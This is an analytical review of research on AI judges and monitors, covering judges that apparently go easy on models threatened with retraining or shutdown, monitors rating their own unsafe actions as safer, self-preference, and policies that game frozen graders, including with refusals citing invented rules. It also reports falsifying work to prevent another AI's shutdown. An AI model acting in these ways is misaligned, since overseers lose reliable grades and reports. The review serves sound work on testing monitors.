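A difference can also have causes other than partiality. Some judges change their verdict when they grade the same text again, and a judge may react to any added sentence. Researchers can check for both by repeating the original grading and by adding an irrelevant sentence as a placebo.

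### When a low score means retraining

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges respond to what will happen to the model they are grading. They assembled 1,520 responses to requests from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. Each response was clearly safe, subtly harmful, openly harmful or a refusal. The set was complete before judging began and never changed.

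Three judges labeled every response safe or unsafe under four system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before its task), for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added one consequence: models with consistently low scores would be retrained, such models would be permanently shut down, or models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

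The largest shift on the safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering. It called 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe under the baseline prompt and 23.3% under one of the others. Most shifts were much smaller. Averaging the detailed results for the two safety benchmarks gives a fall of 1.6 percentage points in unsafe verdicts. (The summary in the paper gives averages between 2.2 and 3.5 points, which don't match its own detailed tables.)

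Some of this leniency made the judges more accurate. On HarmBench, the Qwen judge wrongly flagged 10% of the clearly safe responses at baseline and 7.3% under each of the other prompts. Under those prompts, it was more likely to label both safe and unsafe responses as safe.

### Is the judge protecting the model?

The largest shift, to 23.3%, came under the deployment prompt. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that this prompt would make judges stricter, presumably because an unsafe model can do more harm with millions of users. The paper's abstract links the shift to judges going easy on a model to save it from retraining or shutdown, but a shift under the deployment prompt doesn't show that they did.

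Leniency under the deployment prompt could also fit a protective motive, since deployment can plausibly be seen as a reward for the model. But then leniency helps the model under all three prompts, and no condition would make a protective judge stricter. The experiment therefore can't separate a wish to help the model from a general softening in response to important-sounding instructions.

The size of the shifts doesn't fit protection very well either. Gupta and colleagues expected the threat of permanent shutdown to have a larger effect than the threat of retraining. But on the two safety benchmarks, unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 2.2 points under the retraining prompt, 1.3 under the shutdown prompt and 1.2 under the deployment prompt.

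The paper's main statistical argument is that 58 of the 72 combinations of judge, response type, safety benchmark and added prompt moved toward leniency, which would be very unlikely if each were a coin flip. However, this count includes combinations in which nothing changed, and the detailed tables give 56 rather than 58. The breakdown below adds MT-Bench, which the count excludes.

| Benchmark | Fewer unsafe verdicts | No change | More unsafe verdicts |
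|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| MT-Bench | 13 | 3 | 14 |

Of the 62 combinations in the original count that changed, 46 became more lenient. If these were independent coin flips, a split that uneven would occur about once in 10,000 tries. But they are not independent, because the three added prompts share one baseline. A single unusually strict baseline run would make all three look more lenient. In addition, nearly all of the imbalance comes from HarmBench.

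All three judges called the refusals on MT-Bench unsafe more often under every added prompt. The increase was up to 11 points for DeepSeek-V3 and larger for the R1 judge, though the R1 figure is based on only about ten responses. This is the hardest result to explain as protection, because calling a refusal unsafe does not spare the model.

None of the prompts added neutral context as a control. Each addition began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the grading as a monitoring program, a critical audit or a deployment decision, while the baseline had nothing comparable. A sentence about where the results would be stored, for example, might have changed the verdicts just as much.

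Gupta and colleagues also searched R1's written reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't expose this bias. But they searched for keywords that include ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Some of these should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may not have worked as described. Even if the count of zero is correct, it is weak evidence about why the verdicts changed.

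The evidence still shows that these judges' verdicts on identical responses can depend on text that has nothing to do with the response. That is a defect in a grader, but a wish to protect the model remains unproven. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports that models sometimes falsify their work to prevent the shutdown of another AI, but *Peer preservation in LLMs a replication and deep dive* found no significant difference when a low score would instead get a human employee fired.

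### Rating an action it has just taken

The best evidence of partiality comes from models that review their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept an action fixed and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In a second layout, the action appeared in the model's earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in one response. They tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks, among others.

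In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems, and the projects' own tests determined which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated its fixes in a new conversation, its AUC for telling working fixes from broken ones was 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared in its own earlier message and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one response. Ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, whereas raising every rating by the same amount would have left the AUC unchanged.

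In another test, on security, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that encouraged unsafe programming and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the patch was its own. Some individual ratings also reversed. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

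Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. In the baseline layout, Khullar and colleagues changed only the stated author of identical insecure patches, and each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale.

### Why the effect is strongest on fresh actions

Khullar and colleagues put one model's patches into another model's earlier message, and most of the effect disappeared. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, for example, its AUC was 0.99 in both of the self-attributing layouts. If models just read a user's message more critically than an earlier message of their own, the layout should have mattered equally for patches from any source.

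Having written the text is also not enough to make a model lenient. In a discussion of *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a post about the study, one of the researchers said that models showed little systematic leniency toward their own patches in a new conversation. So the leniency mostly requires both the model's own text and a conversation that presents it as the model's own.

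Khullar and colleagues compare this bias to commitment in people, who tend to defend a decision because they made it. They suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may also make a model more likely to keep approving a patch it has just offered as a solution, since doing so is more consistent. This could explain why another model's patch has less effect, as it may not look like something the rating model would have written, which weakens the implied authorship. The same idea may explain why the bias sometimes weakened after longer reasoning. The reasoning disappears from the conversation before the rating, so the remaining text seems to follow less naturally from that conversation.

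This account is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated the mechanism. The experiments also don't settle a question raised by a reader of the post: how much of the effect comes from having the content in the conversation twice, and how much from the process that led to it. Nor is the effect strictly limited to fresh actions, since models also underrated risks in a set of ready-made computer-use scenarios. An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than they did in isolation, although they hadn't chosen it. With ready-made essays, however, implying that the model was the author made seven of ten models harsher on average, Gemma 3 by 2.4 points.

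Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action into a new conversation before rating it, which they say makes the failures relatively easy to avoid. The judges in Zhou's and Wang's training experiments already received each answer as material to grade, not as their own earlier message. This kind of partiality therefore can't have inflated their verdicts, even where the judge and the policy began as the same model.

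### "Your own selection"

Explicit labels had a clearer effect in a second experiment by Chae and colleagues. In their first, ten models scored unlabeled sets of story ideas and showed no significant average self-preference. In the second, the prompt introduced each set either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. To keep quality equal, they paired each judge's own sets with others that the judge had scored almost identically without labels.

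Labeling a set "your own selection" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with labeling it as another model's. The true source made almost no difference. Sets labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false, and sets labeled as another model's averaged 4.50 and 4.48. Because both labels have the same form, something in their meaning must have caused the difference, so the comparison avoids the placebo problem in the experiment on consequences.

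All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, with differences ranging from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for a small Qwen model. Relative to the unlabeled scores, roughly a third of the average difference came from higher scores under the "own" label and two thirds from lower scores under the label for another model. But Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores under the "own" label without clearly lowering them under the other, and GPT-5.5 did the reverse.

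This is partiality, but it doesn't mean a judge will favor a policy trained from the same model, because the labels didn't name a model. A judge told that "another language model" wrote an answer might well be harsher toward the policy.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, after having a separate model rewrite them all in one style. On ten-point scales, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A general preference for its own proposals would be unlikely to make a judge mark them down for feasibility. The labels may instead bring up assumptions about a model's ideas, such as that they are original but hard to carry out.

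These results conflict less than they seem to with Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship hardly matters. Rescaled to 0–10, the label effect would be about 0.7 points for story ideas and 0.2 for proposals, so "within half a point" is compatible with an effect of similar size. Judges may also rely more on labels when they rate something as subjective as a story idea than when they look for a security hole.

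### Model names and filenames

Labels that name real models are also harder to interpret, because models have reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf and colleagues (2025) labeled texts with true and false model names. The name "Claude" consistently raised scores whoever had written the text, and "Gemini" lowered them with every judge, including Gemini. False names moved preferences by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. Because the other judges also favored the name "Claude", a Claude judge that favors it is not necessarily partial to itself.

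*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested a subtler cue, the document's filename. Popov asked three recent models to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. He had written all four without AI help. Only the filename changed, from "Document.md" to versions such as "Document_from_Claude.md" or "Document_from_Sergey.md". He registered his predictions in advance and collected 152 scores for each combination of judge, document and filename, enough to distinguish even small effects from noise.

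Scores typically shifted by 0.1 to 0.2 points and did not consistently favor the judge's own family. Compared with the names of rival models, the name of the judge's own family lowered scores by 0.04 points when GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge and by 0.10 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was, and raised them by 0.05 when Gemini 4 Argon was. In a follow-up with AI-written texts, however, Popov detected some preference for the judge's own family.

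Shifts on single documents were much larger than the averages. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, Claude's name lowered a book extract's score by 0.56 points compared with rival names and raised an exam answer's by 0.75. The effect on the exam answer also depended on how the judge received the document. Compared with a neutral filename, Claude's name raised the answer's score by 0.69 points in the original setup. In small extra tests, the name made almost no difference when a different Claude setup supplied the text in the prompt, and it lowered the score by 0.28 when the judge opened an uploaded file. A stable partiality to Claude would be unlikely to reverse because the document was delivered differently.

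Files with a person's name also scored higher than files without one. Judges clearly react to details that carry no stakes, which is a good reason to include a placebo in the experiment on consequences.

### Compared with the effects of optimization

These effects are mostly smaller than the rises that training produced against frozen judges.

| Experiment | What changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
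| Gupta and colleagues | Stated consequence | Unsafe verdicts on subtly harmful responses fell by 3.6 points on average and 9.8 at most (safety benchmarks) |
| Khullar and colleagues | Place in the conversation | AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.89 |
| Chae and colleagues | "Own" or "another" label | 0.43 points on a seven-point scale |
| Popov | Filename | Typically 0.1–0.2 points out of 10 |
| Zhou | Answers, through training | Accepted wrong answers rose by 24 points with the judge held fixed |
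| Wang | Answers, through training | Accepted wrong answers rose by 31–62 points |

The comparison is rough because the training experiments used small judges on math problems, where answers are clearly right or wrong, while many of the label experiments used much stronger models on matters of taste. The fivefold increase in approvals of insecure patches is also a ratio, so the absolute increase could be a few percentage points or many.

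Shifts in average score are especially hard to compare with acceptance rates. Suppose the scores of wrong answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a label raises them all by 0.43. If the grader's threshold is at the original average, acceptance rises from 50% to 67%. If the threshold is two standard deviations higher, it rises from 2.3% to 5.8%. The same partiality can therefore change the acceptance rate a lot or very little, depending on how many outputs score near the threshold.

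## Tests that separate selection from partiality

To separate selection from partiality, a developer has to change the text while keeping the author the same, and separately change the stated author while keeping the text the same. In each test, a change in leniency must have something to do with whichever one was changed.

Suppose a frozen grader accepts a large share of a trained policy's wrong answers. The table shows what we would expect to see from each source of error. "One-off errors" are repeatable errors without a pattern, such as the hash grader's.

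| Test | Random noise | One-off errors | Blind spot | Partiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the same outputs again | Extra leniency shrinks | No change | No change | No change |
| Grade outputs from before training | No lean toward the policy | No lean toward the policy | Leniency toward anyone's outputs of that kind | Lean toward the policy already present |
| Track false acceptance during training | Little or no rise | Rises as questions repeat | Rises once the policy finds the weakness | High from the start, then flat |
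| Grade answers to new questions | Extra leniency disappears | Disappears | Mostly remains | Remains |
| Use unrelated graders | Disappears | Mostly disappears | Often appears with them too | Disappears unless they share the partiality |
| Cross several policies with several graders | No pattern | Each grader is lenient toward the policy that trained against it | The same, and toward other policies with similar habits | Each grader is lenient toward its favored author, whatever that policy trained against |
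| Change only the stated author or beneficiary | No change | No change | No change | Verdict changes |

The clearest test is to change only the stated author or beneficiary, since only partiality predicts a different verdict. This test can still miss a partial judge that recognizes its own writing and ignores the label. Chae and colleagues presented the judge's own text as someone else's, which helps only if the judge accepts the false label.

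Regrading is the easiest test to run because it needs no new outputs. It also shows how often verdicts change for no apparent reason. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) gave three recent judges the same code changes twice, and 88.5% to 92.4% of the verdicts matched. Some mismatches may have occurred because providers changed the models between the two requests, so a label experiment should collect the grades for all labels at about the same time.

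Tracking must continue well into training because judges weaken at very different speeds. Wang estimated when each judge's rejection rate had fallen to half its original value. With the smaller policy, this took about 19 training steps for OLMo-2-1B and about 192 for Qwen2.5-7B. In three of the four runs with that Qwen judge, the run ended before the rate had halved. A flat curve over the first few dozen steps is therefore weak evidence that the grader has no weakness.

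### What other graders can and can't show

If unrelated graders also become more lenient, partiality toward one policy is a poor explanation. But the graders' errors need to be unrelated, and having different developers doesn't guarantee that. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Training against several judges doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Zhou trained a policy whose answers had to satisfy three judges together. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge not used in the reward rose from 56% to 85%. When the policy trained against a single judge, the share accepted by the Qwen3-14B judge rose from 57% to 77%. The two setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but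 a policy that must satisfy several judges may well end up making the errors that judges in general overlook.

A high score from a second judge can't replace a gold check either. In one set of runs, Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason before grading. The policies' scores from a separate, stronger judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But the policies got some of their high scores with adversarial outputs, such as refusals that cited invented rules.

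Crossing policies with graders can separate the effect of being related to a judge from the effect of having trained against it, which most experiments combine. A researcher could train a Qwen policy against a Llama judge and then have a Qwen judge grade the same answers. Selection predicts that the Llama judge's false acceptance rate will rise more than the Qwen judge's, because the policy learned to exploit its weaknesses. Family partiality predicts that the Qwen judge will be extra lenient.

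*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a regression that can be used to analyze such a grid. It estimates how severe each grader is, how good each model's outputs are, and an interaction for each pairing of grader and model. The interaction is the extra credit a grader gives a model beyond what the grader's severity and the model's quality would predict. A positive interaction between a judge and its own model shows self-preference, but, as in the studies described earlier, it doesn't show whether the judge favors the author or the style. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but aren't evidence about real judges.

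### A two-by-two example

A label experiment is more informative when it includes answers from before and after training. Suppose a researcher collects wrong answers the policy wrote before training, not selected by grade, and wrong answers it wrote after training. The grader scores each answer twice, once with a neutral label and once with a label it might favor, such as "your own answer". The table shows the share of wrong answers the grader accepts in three invented cases.

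| What is at work | Unselected text, neutral label | Unselected text, favored label | Optimized text, neutral label | Optimized text, favored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Partiality alone | 30% | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Both | 30% | 45% | 80% | 88% |

With selection alone, the grader's acceptance depends on the text and not the label, while partiality alone produces the reverse. When both are present, acceptance depends on both, but the favored label adds 15 points for unselected text and only 8 for optimized text. This smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean that the grader is less partial when the text is more convincing.

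That conclusion would be wrong if partiality adds a fixed amount to the grader's underlying score, because acceptance can't exceed 100%. A common way to allow for this limit is to use log-odds:

log-odds = ln(acceptance rate ÷ rejection rate)

The label raises the log-odds of acceptance by almost the same amount for both kinds of text. For unoptimized text, they rise by 0.65, from −0.85 (a 30% acceptance rate) to −0.20 (45%). For optimized text, they rise by 0.61, from 1.39 (80%) to 1.99 (88%). Optimization raises the log-odds for unlabeled text by 2.23, over three times as much as the label does.

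If training had pushed acceptance under the neutral label to 97%, a shift of 0.65 would raise it by only 1.4 points, to 98.4%. An 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,800 wrong answers under each label, compared with about 330 if acceptance started at 80% and about 160 if it started at 30%. (These figures assume different answers under the two labels. Using the same answers under both usually requires fewer.) Several of Wang's judges had acceptance rates of 98% or 99% at the end of training, so a label experiment on those policies' final answers could easily miss real partiality. The experiment would be more likely to detect it on unselected text with an acceptance rate near the middle of the range.

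The log-odds scale is used for convenience and may not reflect how graders work. Measured by the proportional drop in rejections, the label has a larger effect on optimized text (from 20% to 12%) than on unselected text (from 70% to 55%). The label's effect can therefore look smaller, equal or larger on optimized text, depending on the scale. Researchers should report all four acceptance rates so that readers can check whether a claim depends on the scale.

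It also helps to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention that treats shifts of less than 0.18 in log-odds as negligible. At an acceptance rate of 30%, a shift of that size is about 4 percentage points. A developer who uses the grader for millions of training rewards may want a stricter limit.

### A proposed test that reverses the reward

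If selection determines which errors survive, then reversing what gets selected should reverse the errors. A researcher could train one policy to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts, and a second policy to produce correct answers that the same grader rejects. False acceptances should then accumulate for the first policy and wrong rejections for the second. The grader would appear to favor the first policy and be biased against the second, although both began as the same model.

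This is only a proposal. None of the training runs that Gupta and Joshi tabulate uses a reversed reward of this kind. Some flip rewards at random, but that doesn't reward a policy for finding the particular correct answers that a grader misjudges.

The second policy's reward would need a gold check, so that the policy earns 1 only when its answer is correct and the grader rejects it. Without the check, it could earn the reward with wrong answers that the grader rightly rejects. The first policy should have the matching rule and earn 1 only when its answer is wrong and the grader accepts it. The grader's prompt should be the same for both policies and shouldn't mention the reward, since a grader that was told about the reversal might help the second policy by rejecting its answers.

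Another version of the test takes less compute because it needs no training. For each question, the researcher draws 16 wrong answers and checks whether the grader accepts any of them, then draws 16 correct answers and checks whether it rejects any. If the grader misjudges 10% of each kind, and its errors on different answers are independent, it will make at least one mistake in 81% of the sets of 16, whether the answers are wrong or correct.

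Many graders don't start out with equal error rates, though. A lenient threshold makes a grader accept wrong answers more often than it rejects correct ones, without any partiality. Zhou's untrained judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones. At those rates, 16 wrong answers would almost always include at least one that it accepted, while 16 correct answers would include at least one that it rejected only 44% of the time. Someone who expected the two errors to be equally common would mistake this difference for partiality.

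Other graders have the opposite imbalance. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a math benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model grader on the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A specialized math reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. For graders that give numerical scores, a researcher can reduce the problem by adjusting the threshold until the two error rates are equal before training either policy.

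Even then, the two policies may not succeed equally. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared lenient and harsh graders in a setting where a program could compute the true score exactly. The policy explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action, and the true score depended on whether it cited the factors that had decided the case. One lenient grader checked only that the cited factors were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant factors. In one case it cited eight factors when only three had decided the outcome. The grader's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

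In the first set of runs, lenient graders did about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones, relative to how often each preferred the worse of two explanations. The ratio was 3.2 in a replication, but that estimate was too uncertain to establish the size of the difference. Most of these graders were programs that took no account of the author, so partiality can't explain the difference. A reversed policy that succeeds somewhat less often than the original would therefore be weak evidence of partiality.

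Arunkumar and colleagues also trained against a language-model judge, which ranked explanations well enough that training did no harm. If errors don't accumulate under the ordinary reward, there is no accumulation to explain by testing the reversed reward.

A symmetrical result would show that selection can produce large one-sided errors with this grader in either direction. It would not rule out a small bonus for the policy, because matching the error rates on the policy's own answers absorbs any bonus into the threshold. Detecting such a bonus would require changing the label.

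### Differential error without training against the judge

A judge's errors can also favor some systems when nobody has trained those systems against the judge. The most detailed example is Li's study of coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step programming tasks. Li collected patches (sets of code changes) that 35 public agents had already submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. All 35 agents ran commands through the same simple program but used different language models or settings. Li used the software projects' own tests as the gold check.

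Three judges, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then decided whether each patch solved its problem. They saw the software project's name, the problem description and the patch, but not the agent's name. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts before the end, so Li left it out of the main analysis. The agents had produced the patches before this grading began, so the verdicts could not have been used to train or select the agents.

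The false acceptance rate still varied widely between agents, from 8% to 95% for Gemini, from 10% to 90% for GPT-5 mini and from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol.

Part of such a range could arise because agents fail on different problems. Li therefore distinguishes two ways a judge's errors can be independent of the agent. The judge's overall error rates could be the same for every agent, or its chance of accepting a patch could be the same for every agent given the problem and the test result. A judge could meet the second standard but not the first. For example, if one agent solves problems whose solutions are hard to recognize, the judge will wrongly reject more of its patches overall, even if it treats every agent alike on each problem.

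To test the second standard, Li shuffled the verdicts 9,999 times among agents that had the same result on the same problem. If the agent made no difference, the real data should have looked like the shuffled data. For all three judges, acceptance rates varied more between agents in the real data than in any shuffle.

On the same problems, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' leniency toward its failures averaged 0.82. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' working patches, but false acceptance rose faster with ability, so they were worse at telling stronger agents' working patches from failed ones.

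Li later repeated the test with eight configurations of OpenHands, a different coding agent, on the same 250 problems. The average correlation was 0.94, and the judges accepted failed patches from the top four configurations 18 to 28 points more often than those from the bottom four.

A natural explanation is that stronger agents make subtler mistakes, which judges are more likely to miss. This requires neither partiality nor training against the judge. But Li's data don't establish it, and one related prediction failed badly on the coding problems. If judges were accepting near misses, they should have been more lenient toward failures on problems that most other agents had solved. They were more lenient in an earlier analysis of agents that browse the web. On the coding problems, however, false acceptance was 38 to 48 points lower when every other agent had solved the problem than when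 none had.

The agent's final message to the user is another possible cause, since a confident summary might persuade a judge. Li tested this by giving the judges the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own final message, or, as a placebo, the patch with a message the same agent had written about another problem. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, none distinguishable from zero. This doesn't explain the main result, because the judges there never saw such messages, but it makes a large average effect of the messages unlikely.

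The judges saw no names, so a partial judge would have had to recognize the author from the code. It would also have had to favor strong agents in general, because the pattern appeared across models from many companies and with judges from both OpenAI and Google. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that strong agents are better at hiding mistakes, or at least at avoiding obvious ones. Differential error alone therefore does not prove that a system was optimized against the judge or that the judge is partial to it.

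The tracking test is harder to interpret for trained policies because training can make a policy more capable, and a judge may accept more of a capable policy's remaining mistakes even if that judge had no part in the training. Developers can check for this by training a second policy to similar ability with a gold check as its reward. In Zhou's experiment, this kind of control changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than a point, so greater ability can't explain the large rise in the gap after training on the judge's choices.

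### Separating task mix from agent-specific error

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Li selected 20 such pairs of versions before collecting any of the judges' verdicts, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. The error in a comparison is the judge's estimate of the difference in success rate minus the difference measured by the tests.

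Li splits this error into two parts. The task-mix part is the error that would occur if the judge treated both versions as it treats other agents with the same result on the same problem. The agent-specific part is the remainder. The agent-specific part averaged 6.4 points in absolute value, and the task-mix part averaged 3.5. The total error averaged only 3.8 points because the parts often cancel. A judge that accepts many failed patches makes the gap between two versions look smaller, while extra leniency toward the better version makes it look larger.

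In one example, a change in settings and software for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate on the tests by 0.4 points, which is well within the range of chance. GPT-5 mini judged the new version 8.0 points better, and GPT-6 Sol judged it 9.6 points better. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge declared an upgrade that the tests could not confirm. But the judges' decisions differed from the tests' in only 18% of comparisons, compared with about 33% for simulated judges with similar accuracy but no dependence on the agent.

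The calculation only subtracts what other agents' patches predict, so "agent-specific" does not necessarily mean partiality. An unusual coding style or a habit of making subtle mistakes would count as agent-specific.

Li's study of customer-service agents shows how easily a habit can be mistaken for favoritism. GPT-4o and an older Claude model handled the same retail requests, and the gold check was whether the database ended in the correct state. GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower than the Claude model on this check, but GPT-6 Sol, a judge from the company that made GPT-4o, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher.

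The judge's explanations suggest a less suspicious cause. The agents' written rules forbade using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. All of Claude's conversations broke this rule, and its successful retail conversations broke it 7.4 times on average, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4o's. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The database check did not test for this rule, but the judge's prompt required it to check compliance, so some of these "errors" were correct applications of a stricter standard. GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, erred in the opposite direction by being more lenient toward Claude's failures.

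The whole study warrants some caution because it has one author, its code and individual verdicts are private, and GPT-6 Sol helped substantially with the design, analysis and writing. The tests are also sometimes wrong. A separate language model, given the correct solution, disputed the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. These disputes were no more common for stronger agents, so they don't seem to explain the pattern, but no human had yet checked the patches.

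### Why an old calibration fails on a new version

A standard way to correct for a judge's mistakes is to measure its error rates on labeled outputs and then adjust the share that it accepts:

estimated success rate = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) ÷ (acceptance rate for correct outputs − false acceptance rate)

Developers can reuse the error rates measured on the old version, and avoid labeling the new version's outputs, only if the judge treats both versions alike.

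Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the old version's correct outputs and 50% of its wrong ones, and both versions are right 60% of the time. The judge then accepts 74% of the old version's outputs. If the new version's mistakes are a little more convincing and the judge accepts 60% of them, it accepts 78% of the new version's outputs. The new version looks 4 points better, although the two are equally good. Correcting with the old version's acceptance rates puts the new version's success rate at (78 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 70%. It now looks 10 points better, because the correction divides the 4-point gap by 0.4.

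With Li's coding agents, the old calibration made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase comes from dividing by a small number, because the judges were poor at separating working patches from failed ones. When Li simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent, the correction multiplied their average error by only about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with more than 5 for the real judges. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because the correction broke down for at least one comparison in about a quarter of the resampled datasets. For Claude Opus 5.5, on the patches it did grade, the correction raised the average error much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

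The same correction would hide selection for a policy in training. A developer who measured the judge's false acceptance rate before training and kept using that rate would count most of the newly accepted wrong answers as real improvement.

### What a fixed labeled set certifies

Another common safeguard is a fixed set of human-labeled outputs that the judge regrades from time to time. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) uses such a set to tell whether a score fell because the product got worse or because the judge changed. In a test that replaced the provider's judge with another version, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

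The outputs and their labels never change, so a lasting change in the judge's scores on them can only come from the judge. But because the set is fixed, the method does not measure errors on other outputs. The grader described earlier misjudges 10 of 100 kinds of wrong answer. On a fixed set covering every kind, its false acceptance rate would stay at 10% throughout training, even as its rate on the trained policy's answers rose to 100%.

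When acceptance rises, a stable result on the fixed set makes a change in the judge an unlikely cause. Estimating how often the judge is wrong about the policy's current outputs requires checking a fresh random sample of them that the judge didn't select.

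## When both causes are present, and what each diagnosis calls for

Selection and partiality can act together in a way that a label experiment would miss. Suppose a judge ignores any statement about who wrote an answer, but accepts 60% of the wrong answers that it takes for its own and 30% of the others. If it takes half of a policy's wrong answers for its own, it accepts 45% of them. Training rewards the accepted answers, so the policy drifts toward whatever wording or layout the judge takes for its own. Once the judge takes 95% of the policy's wrong answers for its own, it accepts 58.5% of them.

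Only some of the policy's outputs trigger this leniency, so it can affect which of them wins, unlike a fixed bonus for everything the policy writes. The judge is partial because its leniency depends on which author it attributes an output to, but changing the label would not change its verdicts.

### Disguising the text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) provided early evidence for recognition. It fine-tuned judges in ways that changed how well they recognized their own summaries. The better a judge recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them.

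Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the text instead of the judge. Each judge read a long passage, a multiple-choice question and two answers, one of them its own, each with short reasons. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, its preference for an answer correlated with labeling that answer as its own (0.63). Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows results for four judges that Mahbub and Feng added as a check.

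| Judge | Chose the right answer over its own wrong one | Recognized its own answers (all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The synonyms could have made the answers worse, but human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples. The same edits also affected judges less when the edited answer was another model's.

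The table doesn't fit the recognition account very well. Mistral improved the most, yet it rarely recognized its own answers even before the edit. Perhaps the judges prefer text they find predictable. Swapping in a synonym makes a judge's own text less predictable to it, and probably matters less in text that was less predictable to begin with. That preference would be a blind spot for familiar wording, and it would also explain why the edits had less effect on other models' answers.

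Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but recognition and self-preference both rose. Their explanation is that, without a difference in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with and identified it as its own. Paraphrasing can remove cues in the wording, but it can't remove a mistaken belief that the judge shares with the answer's author.

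Mahbub and Feng also swapped the reasons attached to the two answers. The three stronger judges chose the right answer more often when it came with a reason they had written themselves, which the researchers attribute to recognition. But stronger models probably also write more convincing reasons, which could equally explain why the two weaker judges did worse when a rival's reason supported their own wrong answer.

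### Changing the judge's ability to recognize itself

A more direct test would leave the text unchanged and interfere with self-recognition inside the judge. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) identified a vector in a model's internal activations linked to recognizing its own text. Adding or subtracting such a vector while the model runs (called steering) can change whether the model claims a text as its own.

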